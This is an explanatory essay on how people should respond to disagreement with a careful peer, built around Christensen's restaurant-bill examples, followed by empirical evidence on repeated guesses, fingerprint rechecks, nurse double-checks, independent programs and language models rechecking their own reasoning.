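The standard discussion compares two examples. In one, which Christensen calls Mental Math, he and a friend agree to tip 20 per cent, split the bill evenly and round each share up to a whole dollar. Each does the sum once in their head. He gets $43 and she gets $45. They have done this many times with equally good records, and when they disagreed and checked with a calculator, each turned out to be right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine or coffee. Christensen (2007) concluded from an earlier version of the example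 in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that he should give the two figures roughly equal credence. Most philosophers accept something close to this.

In Careful Checking, a man uses pencil and paper to work out his share of a clearly printed total. He checks the answer, then redoes the problem in a few different ways on a well-tested calculator. He feels alert throughout and gets $43 every time. Then his friend announces $45. He saw her writing and pressing buttons too, and she assures him that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and kept getting the same figure. Many people think, and Christensen largely agrees, that he should hardly lower his confidence at all and should suspect that something odd has happened to her.

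As far as he can tell, she was as careful as he was in both examples, so why may he favour his own answer in only one?

### The Independence principle

Philosophers call a view of disagreement *conciliatory* if it often requires people to move their opinions a long way towards a dissenting peer's, and *steadfast* if it generally lets them keep their confidence. Christensen traces the split to whether people may use their own reasoning about the disputed point when judging a dissenter's credentials.

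His *Independence principle* rules this out. It requires him to assess the other person "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". (Despite its name, the principle isn't about whether two people's errors are independent.) Without it, he could argue in Mental Math that the answer is $43, his friend said $45, and so she must be wrong this time, however good her record. An amateur could dismiss any number of experts the same way.

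Careful Checking looks like a counterexample to Christensen's principle. The person who checked suspects his friend only because she got $45, and that answer is suspicious only because his own calculations make him sure it is wrong. Ernest Sosa said of a similar case that he had no reason to think less of his opponent independent of their disagreement. Jennifer Lackey concluded that Christensen should give the principle up. On her view in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008), the force of a disagreement depends partly on how much justified confidence a person had beforehand and partly on what they know about their own situation.

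### What could explain the disagreement?

Christensen replies that he can defend his answer without using the sum. He first argues that someone who checks an easy problem this thoroughly will almost never keep getting the same wrong answer, so two such people will very rarely sincerely report different answers. Since he and his friend have reported different answers, one of them probably did not really check carefully or is not being sincere.

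In Mental Math, the disagreement has a much more ordinary explanation. People often make slips in mental arithmetic without noticing, and neither friend can tell by introspection that he didn't make one. Repeated checking in several ways makes a slip very improbable, which leaves stranger explanations. One of the friends might be drunk, having a psychotic episode, or too exhausted to check properly. One might also be joking, lying for fun, or conducting a psychological experiment.

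He can rule out many of these possibilities for himself. He knows that he isn't joking and that he was paying attention, and he has no memory of taking drugs. Lackey calls such knowledge *personal information*. He has much less of it about his friend, whose assurances could be part of a joke. So the fault is more likely to be hers.

This argument doesn't use the figure $43, so the diner could have worked it out before the bill arrived. *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) makes the same point with another sum, for which Christensen gets 17 and his friend gets 13. Readers agree that he should keep his confidence even though he never tells them the problem, so their agreement can't depend on his having solved it correctly. He relied on facts about his reasoning, such as how often he had checked it, not on its being right.

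### Putting numbers on it

Some invented figures show how much work the checking does. Suppose each diner makes an everyday slip on 3 per cent of mental sums. Suppose also that the chance of an exotic fault is 1 in 10,000 for the friend, as far as Christensen can tell, but only 1 in 100,000 for himself, because of his personal information. Leaving aside the cases in which both are wrong, and treating errors as rare and independent, once they disagree

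chance that he is right ≈ her chance of error ÷ (her chance of error + his chance of error)

In Mental Math this is 0.0301 ÷ (0.0301 + 0.03001), or 50.07 per cent. His personal information does favour him, as Christensen notes in a footnote, but negligibly. If careful checking cuts each person's rate of slips to 1 in a million, the chance rises to 0.000101 ÷ (0.000101 + 0.000011), or about 90 per cent.

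| Chance of an everyday error, for each diner | Chance that he is right, if they disagree |
|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |
| None | 91% |

His advantage remains small until everyday errors are about as rare as exotic ones. However often he checks, the probability that he is right can't go above 91 per cent, because it then depends only on exotic faults, which she is ten times as likely as he is to have. If he had reason to fear a fault that gives no warning, such as the pilot's lack of oxygen, his personal information would be of little use and the probability would drop back towards 50 per cent.

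Both diners also started from a number printed on the bill. If the total is $71, each diner's half with tip is $42.60, which rounds up to $43. A diner who misread the 1 as a 4 would start from $74, get $44.40 and round up to $45. Like the person who copied 47 as 41, they would get the same wrong answer by every method until they looked at the bill again.

If each diner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the total, that risk is much larger than the other two. The chance that he is right becomes 0.001101 ÷ (0.001101 + 0.001011), or only about 52 per cent. Christensen's example excludes this risk by stipulating that the figures are clear and unambiguous. At a real table, reading the total aloud to each other would help more than repeating the arithmetic. If they find that they started from the same number, a misreading can't explain their disagreement, and he can go back to being about 90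 per cent confident.

Even then, he can hold firm and still take her answer into account. Before she spoke, he could be over 99.99 per cent sure of $43, so falling to 90 per cent is a large change in the odds. To stay at 99 per cent, he would need to think that she had about a 1 in 900 chance of an exotic fault. That chance is plausible for a friend who likes practical jokes, but far-fetched for one who never jokes about money.

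If the friend is sincere, she can make the same argument for $45. Each of them would be reasoning well on the information they have, though at most one can be right. A waiter who knew only that two careful people disagreed would have no reason to prefer either figure.

Suppose a third diner checks just as carefully and also gets $45. Christensen can then be right only if both women have gone wrong, and if their faults are independent, the odds against him are more than 1,000 to 1. This fits Elga's view that someone who gets one answer to an arithmetic problem while 99 peers get another should become extremely confident that the majority is right. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the two women planned a joke together, Christensen's chance of being right goes back up to about 90 per cent.

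### Is the reply really independent?

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, doubts that Christensen can separate facts about his reasoning from the reasoning itself. Bogardus raises this objection about a different dinner case, in which the friend's figure for one share is more than the whole bill, but it would apply here too. Christensen knows that he checked his answer because he remembers doing so or was aware of it at the time. That memory or awareness is of the reasoning itself, so Bogardus doesn't see how Christensen has set the reasoning aside.

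But remembering that one used a calculator is different from trusting the number on its display. If he had got $45 and she had got $43, he could have given the same defence with only the figures changed. The question-begging argument in Mental Math would fail after that swap, because it starts from the premise that the answer is $43. He does need evidence that people who check like this are usually right, and that evidence can't come only from his own sums, or he would be repeating Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. An outside record, or a calculator that someone else has tested, would be enough.

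It is harder to say exactly what the principle excludes. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a friend who is especially bad at sums with 7s in them, on an evening when the bill contains three. Christensen should be allowed to take that into account, even though he calculated his own share from the same digits. So the principle has to exclude the figures on the bill only when he uses them to work out the answer again and then conclude that the friend is wrong.

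Personal information can also be irrelevant. Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence* adapts a case in which a teacher, Keith, sees a man hide a library book under his coat. Keith recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he knows well, and the man runs when Keith calls out Tom's name. Keith's colleague Terence, who also knows Tom, replies that Tom said he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin.

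Keith began with strong justified confidence, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. Besong argues that, on the most straightforward reading of Lackey's view, Keith could therefore remain as sure as before, which seems dogmatic. Besong allows that Lackey may have meant something weaker, but objects that weaker versions leave it unclear when confidence matters.

Christensen's account handles the case better, because on it, holding firm depends on which explanations of the disagreement are still open. Keith may be sober, sincere and wide awake, but none of that helps him tell one twin from the other. Mistaking one twin for the other is like misreading the total, because looking at the thief more carefully, or going over the memory again, would probably give the same answer.

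### When one answer looks absurd

Some answers hardly need checking. In another version of the restaurant case, which Elga takes from Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 surely doesn't have to treat the two figures as equally likely.

The *equal weight view*, which Elga defends, does not always call for equal credence. On this view, a person should ask how likely they would have thought themselves to be right, before working on the problem, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how much scratch paper each person had, how confident each felt and whether the sum involves carrying many 1s. They can't include the detailed steps of the calculation, since going through those would mean solving the problem again.

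Finding the friend's answer absurd is one of these circumstances. Suppose the diner was right in 19 of 20 earlier disagreements where she found her friend's answer absurd. She should now be 95 per cent confident in her own figure, even though they are peers in ordinary disagreements. The 90 per cent in Careful Checking is the same kind of conditional probability.

Elga then supposes that the friend finds $28 just as insane, which restores the symmetry. If each of them has had to back down about half the time in such disputes, Elga thinks they should consider the two answers equally likely.

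Bogardus, who also defends the equal weight view, finds this deeply implausible. In the version he discusses, the friend's figure for one share is $450, more than the whole bill. Bogardus says that anyone can just see that this is wrong and is entitled to go on thinking so, whatever the friend's reaction or the track record.

Bogardus has the more natural verdict, but the case asks readers to imagine that a diner has been wrong half the time when comparing a share with the total, which is very strange because people almost never get that wrong. A diner who had sincerely "just seen" such things and had that record would have good reason to distrust the experience. Readers may be siding with Bogardus because they don't really accept that anyone could have such a record.

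### Trick questions

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving argue against the Independence principle with a case in which the explanation of the friend's mistake seems to come from the disputed reasoning itself. Someone is taking a multiple-choice maths test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a problem about dice, they are about to choose C when they notice that it counts the 2 twice, so they choose A. A friend who is equally good at these tests says C.

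It seems reasonable to conclude that the friend fell for the decoy. Arsenault and Irving think the natural way to reach that conclusion is to reason from the mathematics that C counts the 2 twice and the friend must have missed it. They add that anyone who wanted to make sure would go back over the mathematics rather than check whether C had really seemed to be a decoy.

Christensen answers that the person can rely instead on a fact about their reasoning. They seemed to spot a trap, and the friend chose the answer that looked like the trap. People in that position are usually right, and anyone could have predicted that before seeing the problem.

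He tests the two explanations by changing the exam. The new exam has as many double decoys, which are correct answers that look like traps, as ordinary traps. When the two friends have disagreed in this way before, each has been right equally often. The person has the same thought about the 2, and the friend again says C. The person can still give the same mathematical explanation of the friend's error, but it would now be unreasonable to dismiss the friend, because people taking this exam are as likely to seem to spot a trap when they are wrong as when they are right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

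This reply is strong because changing only the track record changes the verdict. Rechecking the mathematics makes sense on Christensen's view too, for the same reason as adding up a bill again. But on the exam with double decoys, getting the same answer again would be weak evidence, because the person would probably fall for the same mistake and have the same moment of insight.

Once people have an independent reason to trust themselves, they can still use their own reasoning to identify a friend's mistake, such as "she counted the 2 twice." Christensen compares this to owning a good almanac that puts Barcelona's population above 1.6 million, while a friend's almanac puts it below. The friend's publisher pays high-school students to collect figures from random Reddit threads. That is a good reason to ignore the friend's almanac, and the owner of the good almanac can then use it to identify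 the friend's almanac's error.

### What each side keeps

Defenders of the steadfast view keep their verdict about Careful Checking, and they can also insist that it matters who did the sum correctly. Thomas Kelly imagines two peers whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and after comparing notes both move to 0.5. Kelly objects to treating them as if they had equal reason to change their minds, when only one had misjudged the evidence.

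Christensen accepts that the two peers are not in the same position. The peer who began at 0.8 should have changed his mind anyway, because of the original evidence. Moving to 0.5 is the right response to learning about the disagreement, but it doesn't repair the earlier mistake. Likewise, if the bill is $71, the friend's $45 in Mental Math still rests on a faulty calculation after she lowers her confidence in it.

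The conciliatory side keeps the Independence principle and the verdict about Mental Math. The diner who got the sum right can't use that as a reason to hold firm, because he doesn't know he got it right, and his friend feels just as sure that she did.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, suggests that the two sides are partly using "ought" in different senses. "Correctly multiply 5 and 6" and "make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6" are different instructions, though people who make no mistakes do the same thing under both. In one sense, the diner who correctly got $43 ought to go on believing it, because the bill supports that total. In the other sense, which concerns what to think next given one's beliefs about one's own reliability, the diner ought to match their confidence to that reliability, which is about 50 per cent in Mental Math. Bradley's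 proposal does not make the steadfast answer any more useful to the diners, since if told to "believe the correct total", both would think they were already doing so.

Christensen warns against holding firm on controversial subjects the way one may on checked arithmetic. People can be extremely confident in arithmetic partly because those who check it almost never disagree. In politics or philosophy, careful people disagree all the time, so an ordinary error of judgement remains a likely explanation for their disagreement, however long each has thought.

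Elga is less worried that this will force people to suspend judgement about everything. Two friends with opposed views on abortion have usually disagreed about many related questions too, and each thinks the other got most of them wrong, so they don't regard each other as peers on abortion. Elga admits that his view still requires much more deference than most people show. Christensen says in the 3:16 AM interview *disagreement 1* that he is probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

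## How often do people catch their own errors by looking again?

The error rates for the bookkeeper and the diners came from made-up examples. To measure real error rates, researchers need to have the same people answer the same questions twice, and to know the right answers. Psychologists have done this with guesses about dates and percentages, and forensic scientists with fingerprints.

### Two guesses from one person

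In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then surprised one group by immediately asking for a second, different guess to each question. Another group made their second guesses three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students in Leuven after registering their plan. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the guesses and the truth, for both experiments.

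| Experiment | Second guess made | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups the second guesses were worse than the first, so people who replaced their first guess would have lost accuracy. But the average of the two was better than either. If the true figure is 30 and someone guesses 20 and then 44, the guesses miss by 10 and 14, while their average misses by only 2. The errors partly cancel because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. When both guesses are too high or both too low, the error of the average is halfway between their two errors.

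In Vul and Pashler's study, averaging a person's two guesses reduced the error of the first guess by about 8 per cent when the second guess came immediately and by about 18 per cent when it came three weeks later. They estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a delayed one about a third. In Steegen and colleagues' Leuven study, the delay made almost no difference, with reductions of 8 per cent without it and 10 per cent with it. The delay did increase the average's advantage over the second guess in Leuven, but Vul and Pashler's data showed no significant increase in that advantage. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence for a benefit from delay mixed.

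Much more data came from a Dutch casino chain, which in 2013, 2014 and 2015 invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. The closest guess won €100,000. Players made about 1.2 million guesses, and each year roughly 60,000 people guessed more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) calculated how many different people's guesses would be as accurate as several guesses by one person. Ten guesses by one person were as accurate as guesses from between 1.6 and 2.0 different people, and an unlimited number would have been as accurate as guesses from only 1.6 to 2.1.

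Their explanation divides each guess's error into three parts: a bias that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise. The expected squared errors are then

average of *t* guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/*t*

average of guesses by *T* people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/*T*

where μ is the bias everyone shares, τ² is the variance of the personal biases and σ² is the variance of the noise. One person's repeated guesses reduce only the noise, whereas other people's guesses reduce the personal biases too. Once van Dolder and van den Assem had removed the effects of learning, they found that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. If noise contributes 1 unit of error, personal bias then contributes 2. Leaving out the common bias, a single guess has an error of 3, two guesses by one person 2.5, unlimited guesses by that person 2, and guesses by two people 1.5.

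Adding guessers can't remove a bias they all share. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278. The ordinary mean, which is more sensitive to enormous guesses, was over 224,000.

In the casino data, averaging a player's two guesses helped more when the player waited longer between them. When players made both guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent. The correlation settled at about 0.5 after several weeks, and averaging guesses made more than five weeks apart reduced the squared error by about 30 per cent. But the players chose when to guess again, and in the meantime they could talk to friends or think of a better way to estimate. Unlike in the laboratory, their second guesses were better than their first. The researchers estimated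 that, even with unlimited delays, averaging any number of guesses from one person would help less than averaging guesses from two people.

### Assuming the first guess was wrong

People might gain more from a second guess if they had to think about the question differently. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half of the students then guessed again. The others were told to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Herzog and Hertwig call this dialectical bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping in the example of Roxanne, who tries to verify her fuel gauge.

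| First guess averaged with | Typical reduction in error | Two guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 0.3% | 7.9% of the time |
| A second guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the instruction, although the figures above suggest that it is worth more than half as much as a second person. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Students who guessed again without the instruction repeated their first date 20.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for those who had it. Each repeated date counts as an improvement of zero, and enough zeros can make the median zero, as happened for 29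 of the 51 students without the instruction.

White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error on the first guesses with the median error of the averages. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a typical error of about 131 years. Another control group, which Herzog and Hertwig added to check whether the prizes explained their result, also improved by 5.1 years.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They saw no reason to exclude repeated answers, since people really are reluctant to change their minds and the instruction is meant to overcome that reluctance. The instruction clearly did so, but if the typical error shrank by five years in every group, the data do not establish that changing more answers made the averages more accurate.

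*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) found that one part of the instruction, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, can reduce or reverse the benefit of averaging their guesses. People who misjudge the direction of their error will make a second guess that is further from the truth.

### The same fingerprints seven months later

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decide whether the two match, come from different fingers, or can't be judged conclusively. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months earlier. The researchers did not tell the examiners that they had seen the pairs before, or how they had done the first time. The researchers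 had chosen difficult pairs and knew which ones came from the same finger.

In the first test, 169 examiners made only six false matches, the errors that could help convict an innocent person. Each was on a different pair of prints. The researchers were able to retest four of these, and no examiner repeated the error. Two now correctly said that the prints came from different fingers, and two found the comparison inconclusive. The errors look like slips, but four cases are very few. Even if examiners repeated 30 per cent of their false matches, four retests would show no repeats about a quarter of the time.

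False exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly decides that two prints come from different fingers, were much more common. The researchers retested 226 of them, with these results:

| Decision on the second look | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same false exclusion | 68 | 30% |
| Inconclusive | 97 | 43% |
| Mark not good enough to compare | 14 | 6% |
| Correct match | 47 | 21% |

The examiners dropped 70 per cent of these errors but replaced only 21 per cent with the right answer. They also wrongly excluded 24 of 792 other pairs of prints from the same finger that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. Allowing for the mix of pairs, Ulery and colleagues found no significant change in the overall rate of false exclusions. As with the guesses, the second answers were no better than the first, but comparing the two could expose errors.

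A different examiner would have repeated about 19 per cent of the false exclusions. If examiners' errors had been independent, that figure would have been close to their ordinary false exclusion rate of 8.8 per cent, so some pairs were misleading for many examiners. The original examiners repeated 30 per cent of their own false exclusions, which reflects both these misleading pairs and whatever was peculiar to each examiner.

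An examiner can repeat an error without seeing the same false detail twice. Some examiners made far more false exclusions than others, so they were more likely to make one on any pair, including a pair they had already got wrong. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the second examiner's advantage to this variation. Someone who has made an error is probably worse than average at the task, so a colleague chosen at random is likely to be better. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) traced differences between examiners to individual thresholds for reaching a decision. An examiner with an unusual threshold may well still have it seven months later.

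The data also give a real likelihood ratio for a repeated answer. Examiners who had correctly judged that two prints came from different fingers repeated that exclusion 90.6 per cent of the time. They repeated false exclusions 30.1 per cent of the time. The ratio is 90.6 ÷ 30.1, or about 3, so a second exclusion by the same examiner roughly triples the odds that the first was right. This is a little higher than the bookkeeper's ratio of 2 and far below her colleague's 185. Ordinary casework, with a different mix of easy and hard prints, would give a different ratio.

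It is unclear how much the seven months contributed. The examiners also judged whether each mark was good enough to identify someone. They repeated that decision 92.2 per cent of the time when they saw a mark again within hours or days, and 89.7 per cent of the time after seven months, so most of the inconsistency in that decision had appeared within days.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and identifies the drug without hearing the first nurse's results. In a *primed* check, the first nurse reveals some of these results, perhaps by asking, "Is this 5 millilitres of paracetamol?" The second nurse then knows what to expect, and may see it even if it is not there.

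In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563, did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent), and skipped or did not finish the check for the other 231.

Among doses that required a check, there were 72 errors per 100 when the check was completed and 71 per 100 when it was not. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, checking was not significantly associated with the number of errors or their potential severity. Checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

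When checking was optional, nurses checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for unchecked doses. Only seven of these checks were independent, so a primed check may be useful when a nurse has a particular reason to want one. But nurses were also more likely to choose a check when they were not multitasking, and the lack of multitasking might itself have prevented errors. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but did not randomly assign doses to be checked.

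Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-check or double-check in a simulation. Seven of the 21 double-check pairs noticed a planted error, compared with two of the 22 single-check pairs. A second person helped, but most pairs still missed the error. In some pairs, the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured them.

Researchers still don't know how much independent checks help on real wards, because nurses so rarely do them. A 2020 review, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only one high-quality study in which double-checking was associated with fewer errors, and none in which it reduced harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks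 Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, also find the evidence insufficient. They attribute poor adherence largely to working conditions, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse. They add that a signature for a second check doesn't show that anyone checked independently.

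### Twenty-seven programs

Separate teams of programmers can avoid priming altogether, because each can finish without seeing the others' work. N-version programming keeps teams separate in the hope that their programs will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program, written separately from the same specification by programmers at two universities. Most of the versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also report this result in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts such a pattern whenever some inputs are harder than others. The programmers could therefore err together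 without copying from one another, as could the two people who computed the position of χ Cephei.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it and stressed that it had tested only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. That hypothesis can be false even if voting makes a system more reliable.

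For systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls, experiments may be unable to justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can, because showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would mean running them for far longer than is practical. The question has become topical again because language models make extra versions easy to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with the method.

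### What makes a second look more useful?

Asking another person gives the clearest improvement. In the casino, one other person's guess helped about as much as any number of further guesses of one's own. A different fingerprint examiner would have caught about 81 per cent of the false exclusions, compared with 70 per cent for the original examiner. If the same examiner rechecked every exclusion, about 2.7 per cent of matching pairs would be wrongly excluded both times. With a different examiner doing the recheck, the figure would be about 1.7 per cent. But asking another person doesn't protect against errors that many people make, such as overestimating what is in a container that looks fuller than it is, or mishandling a difficult case in a program's specification.

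Waiting before answering again is easier than finding another person, and it probably helps with guesses by making the second answer less dependent on the first. However, the best evidence for this comes from players who chose their own delays. A person in a hurry can get a similar benefit by guessing more often. In the casino data, five guesses made close together were about as good as, or better than, two made more than six days apart.

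There are good reasons to hide the first answer, but these studies don't show how much it helps. The nurses did too few independent checks for a comparison. In Basel, only the students told to assume they were wrong could see their first guesses, so the groups differed in both what they were told and what they could see. People tend to stay close to their first guess when they make another, as Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* explains, and hiding it won't make them forget it.

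The Basel instruction to look for overlooked considerations is also the closest thing here to a new method. Its disputed results are weak evidence about clearly different methods, such as adding up a bill by hand and then with a calculator. The 27 programs are more relevant to derivations, but each programmer could choose any method, so the experiment did not compare repeating one method with switching to another.

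Looking again may work differently for guesses and derivations. Averaging two guesses about airports usually helps, but averaging the correct product of 47 and 68, 3,196, with a mistaken answer of 3,146 gives 3,171, which is also wrong. Someone who gets two different products has to find out which is wrong, and can do so by checking the working for a forgotten carry, whereas a guess seldom leaves any working to check. Time may also affect the two differently. A vague impression of how full a container looks can change within weeks, but someone who has learned a wrong rule for subtraction may get the same wrong answer months later.

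## Do language models find their own mistakes when they recheck?

A reasoning model also writes out its working in its chain of thought. It can return to an earlier step at any point, and often does so without being asked.

Correcting a mistake this way takes three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. Suppose a model has written 47 × 68 = 3,146. An old bookkeeping trick, adding up a number's digits until only one is left, is enough to detect the error. It reduces 47 to 2 and 68 to 5. Their product, 10, reduces to 1, but 3,146 reduces to 5. This proves that the total is wrong without showing where the mistake is. The model then has to locate the faulty line, 8 × 47 = 326, and change 326 to 376. It might also get the right answer without the first two steps by redoing the multiplication.

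In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards models for right answers, to train reasoning models that check their work as they go. Researchers have also become more careful about what they count as a correction. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), most of the apparent gains and losses from rechecking in models of up to 12 billion parameters come from formatting. For example, a revised answer can score higher just because the grading software can now read it.

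Reasoning models do seem to have gained some ability to find their own mistakes. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious sign of trouble, such as a contradiction, from those that start from doubt alone. Ordinary models hardly ever made the second kind, while reasoning models made them regularly. But the researchers counted only attempts that went wrong, recovered and ended with the right answer, so their counts can't show how many errors went uncorrected.

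### Most rechecks only confirm

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning of four models on four mathematics benchmarks into steps and had GPT-5 label each one. Often a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. Some of these changed the strategy ("rethinks"), and others rechecked an earlier result. About 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

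Long and colleagues conclude that models check too much. They may be right, but the percentage alone doesn't show that the checks are poor, because a perfect check of mostly correct steps would also mostly confirm. If a model never rejects a correct step, then

share of rechecks that find an error = share of checked steps that are wrong × share of those errors caught

Three very different models could therefore have the same record.

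| Checked steps that are wrong | Errors that the model catches | Rechecks that only confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 10% | Half | 95% |
| 25% | One in five | 95% |

In the first case, a confirmation proves that the step is right. In the last, the model confirms every right step and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which is only slightly better than no evidence.

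The share also varies with the problems and with how the rechecks are collected. Long and colleagues gathered about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems for another part of their study, and GPT-5 judged that roughly 30 per cent of these rechecks had found or corrected an error.

The study's most useful evidence comes from stopping the rechecks. Whenever a model began one, software inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points in the three models tested. For Qwen3-8B, wrong answers rose from 19.0 to 20.4 per cent, which suggests that rechecks had been preventing about 7 per cent of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. The same calculation gives 7 per cent for a small DeepSeek model and 9 per cent for QwQ-32B. These figures could be too low, since the models sometimes rechecked anyway,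 or too high, because the inserted sentence implied that results were correct when they might have been wrong.

Models also keep reasoning after they have an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models reflected between first reaching an answer and committing to a final one. Over 90 per cent of these reflections ended with the same answer as before, and usually under 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

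Checks in the middle of a solution are more common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 19.1 per solution, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, an AI judge rated the new version valid 84 per cent of the time and the old one 64 per cent. The judge looked only at whether each step followed from the ones it used. By that measure, the corrections helped on the whole, but most of the steps they replaced were already valid.

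The models' comments on their own steps also gave some indication of whether those steps were correct. In mathematics and science problems, 78 per cent of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66 per cent of those they were unsure about and 46 per cent of those they criticised. A model's criticism of a step is therefore worth some attention, though it is mistaken nearly half the time.

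Missing an error is often harmless. Lee and colleagues traced which steps each final answer depended on, and found that the answers did not depend on about 80 per cent of the reasoning models' wrong steps, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Only 14 per cent of the wrong steps led to a wrong answer.

### How often does a model catch an error that is there?

To judge how much a recheck is worth, researchers need to know how often it flags wrong steps and how often it flags correct ones. No study covered here reports both rates for the rechecks that a recent reasoning model starts by itself, though several give part of the answer.

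The closest study is Theron (2026), *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, though it used ordinary models. Four models attempted mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but could not see the stated confidence, then looked for the first wrong step in each attempt. It found errors in 2,017 attempts, all on problems that the same model sometimes solved. At the first error, the models' average confidence was between 95 and 99.9 per cent.

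| Model | Confidence fell by 10 points or more at the error | Same fall at a comparable correct step | Went back over its work after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

A fall in Llama's confidence is about twice as likely at an error as at a correct step. But confidence that doesn't fall is almost no evidence that a step is correct, because it stays up at 95.9 per cent of correct steps and 91.3 per cent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.05. The model may have given a percentage without reworking the step, so these figures may understate how informative a real recheck could be.

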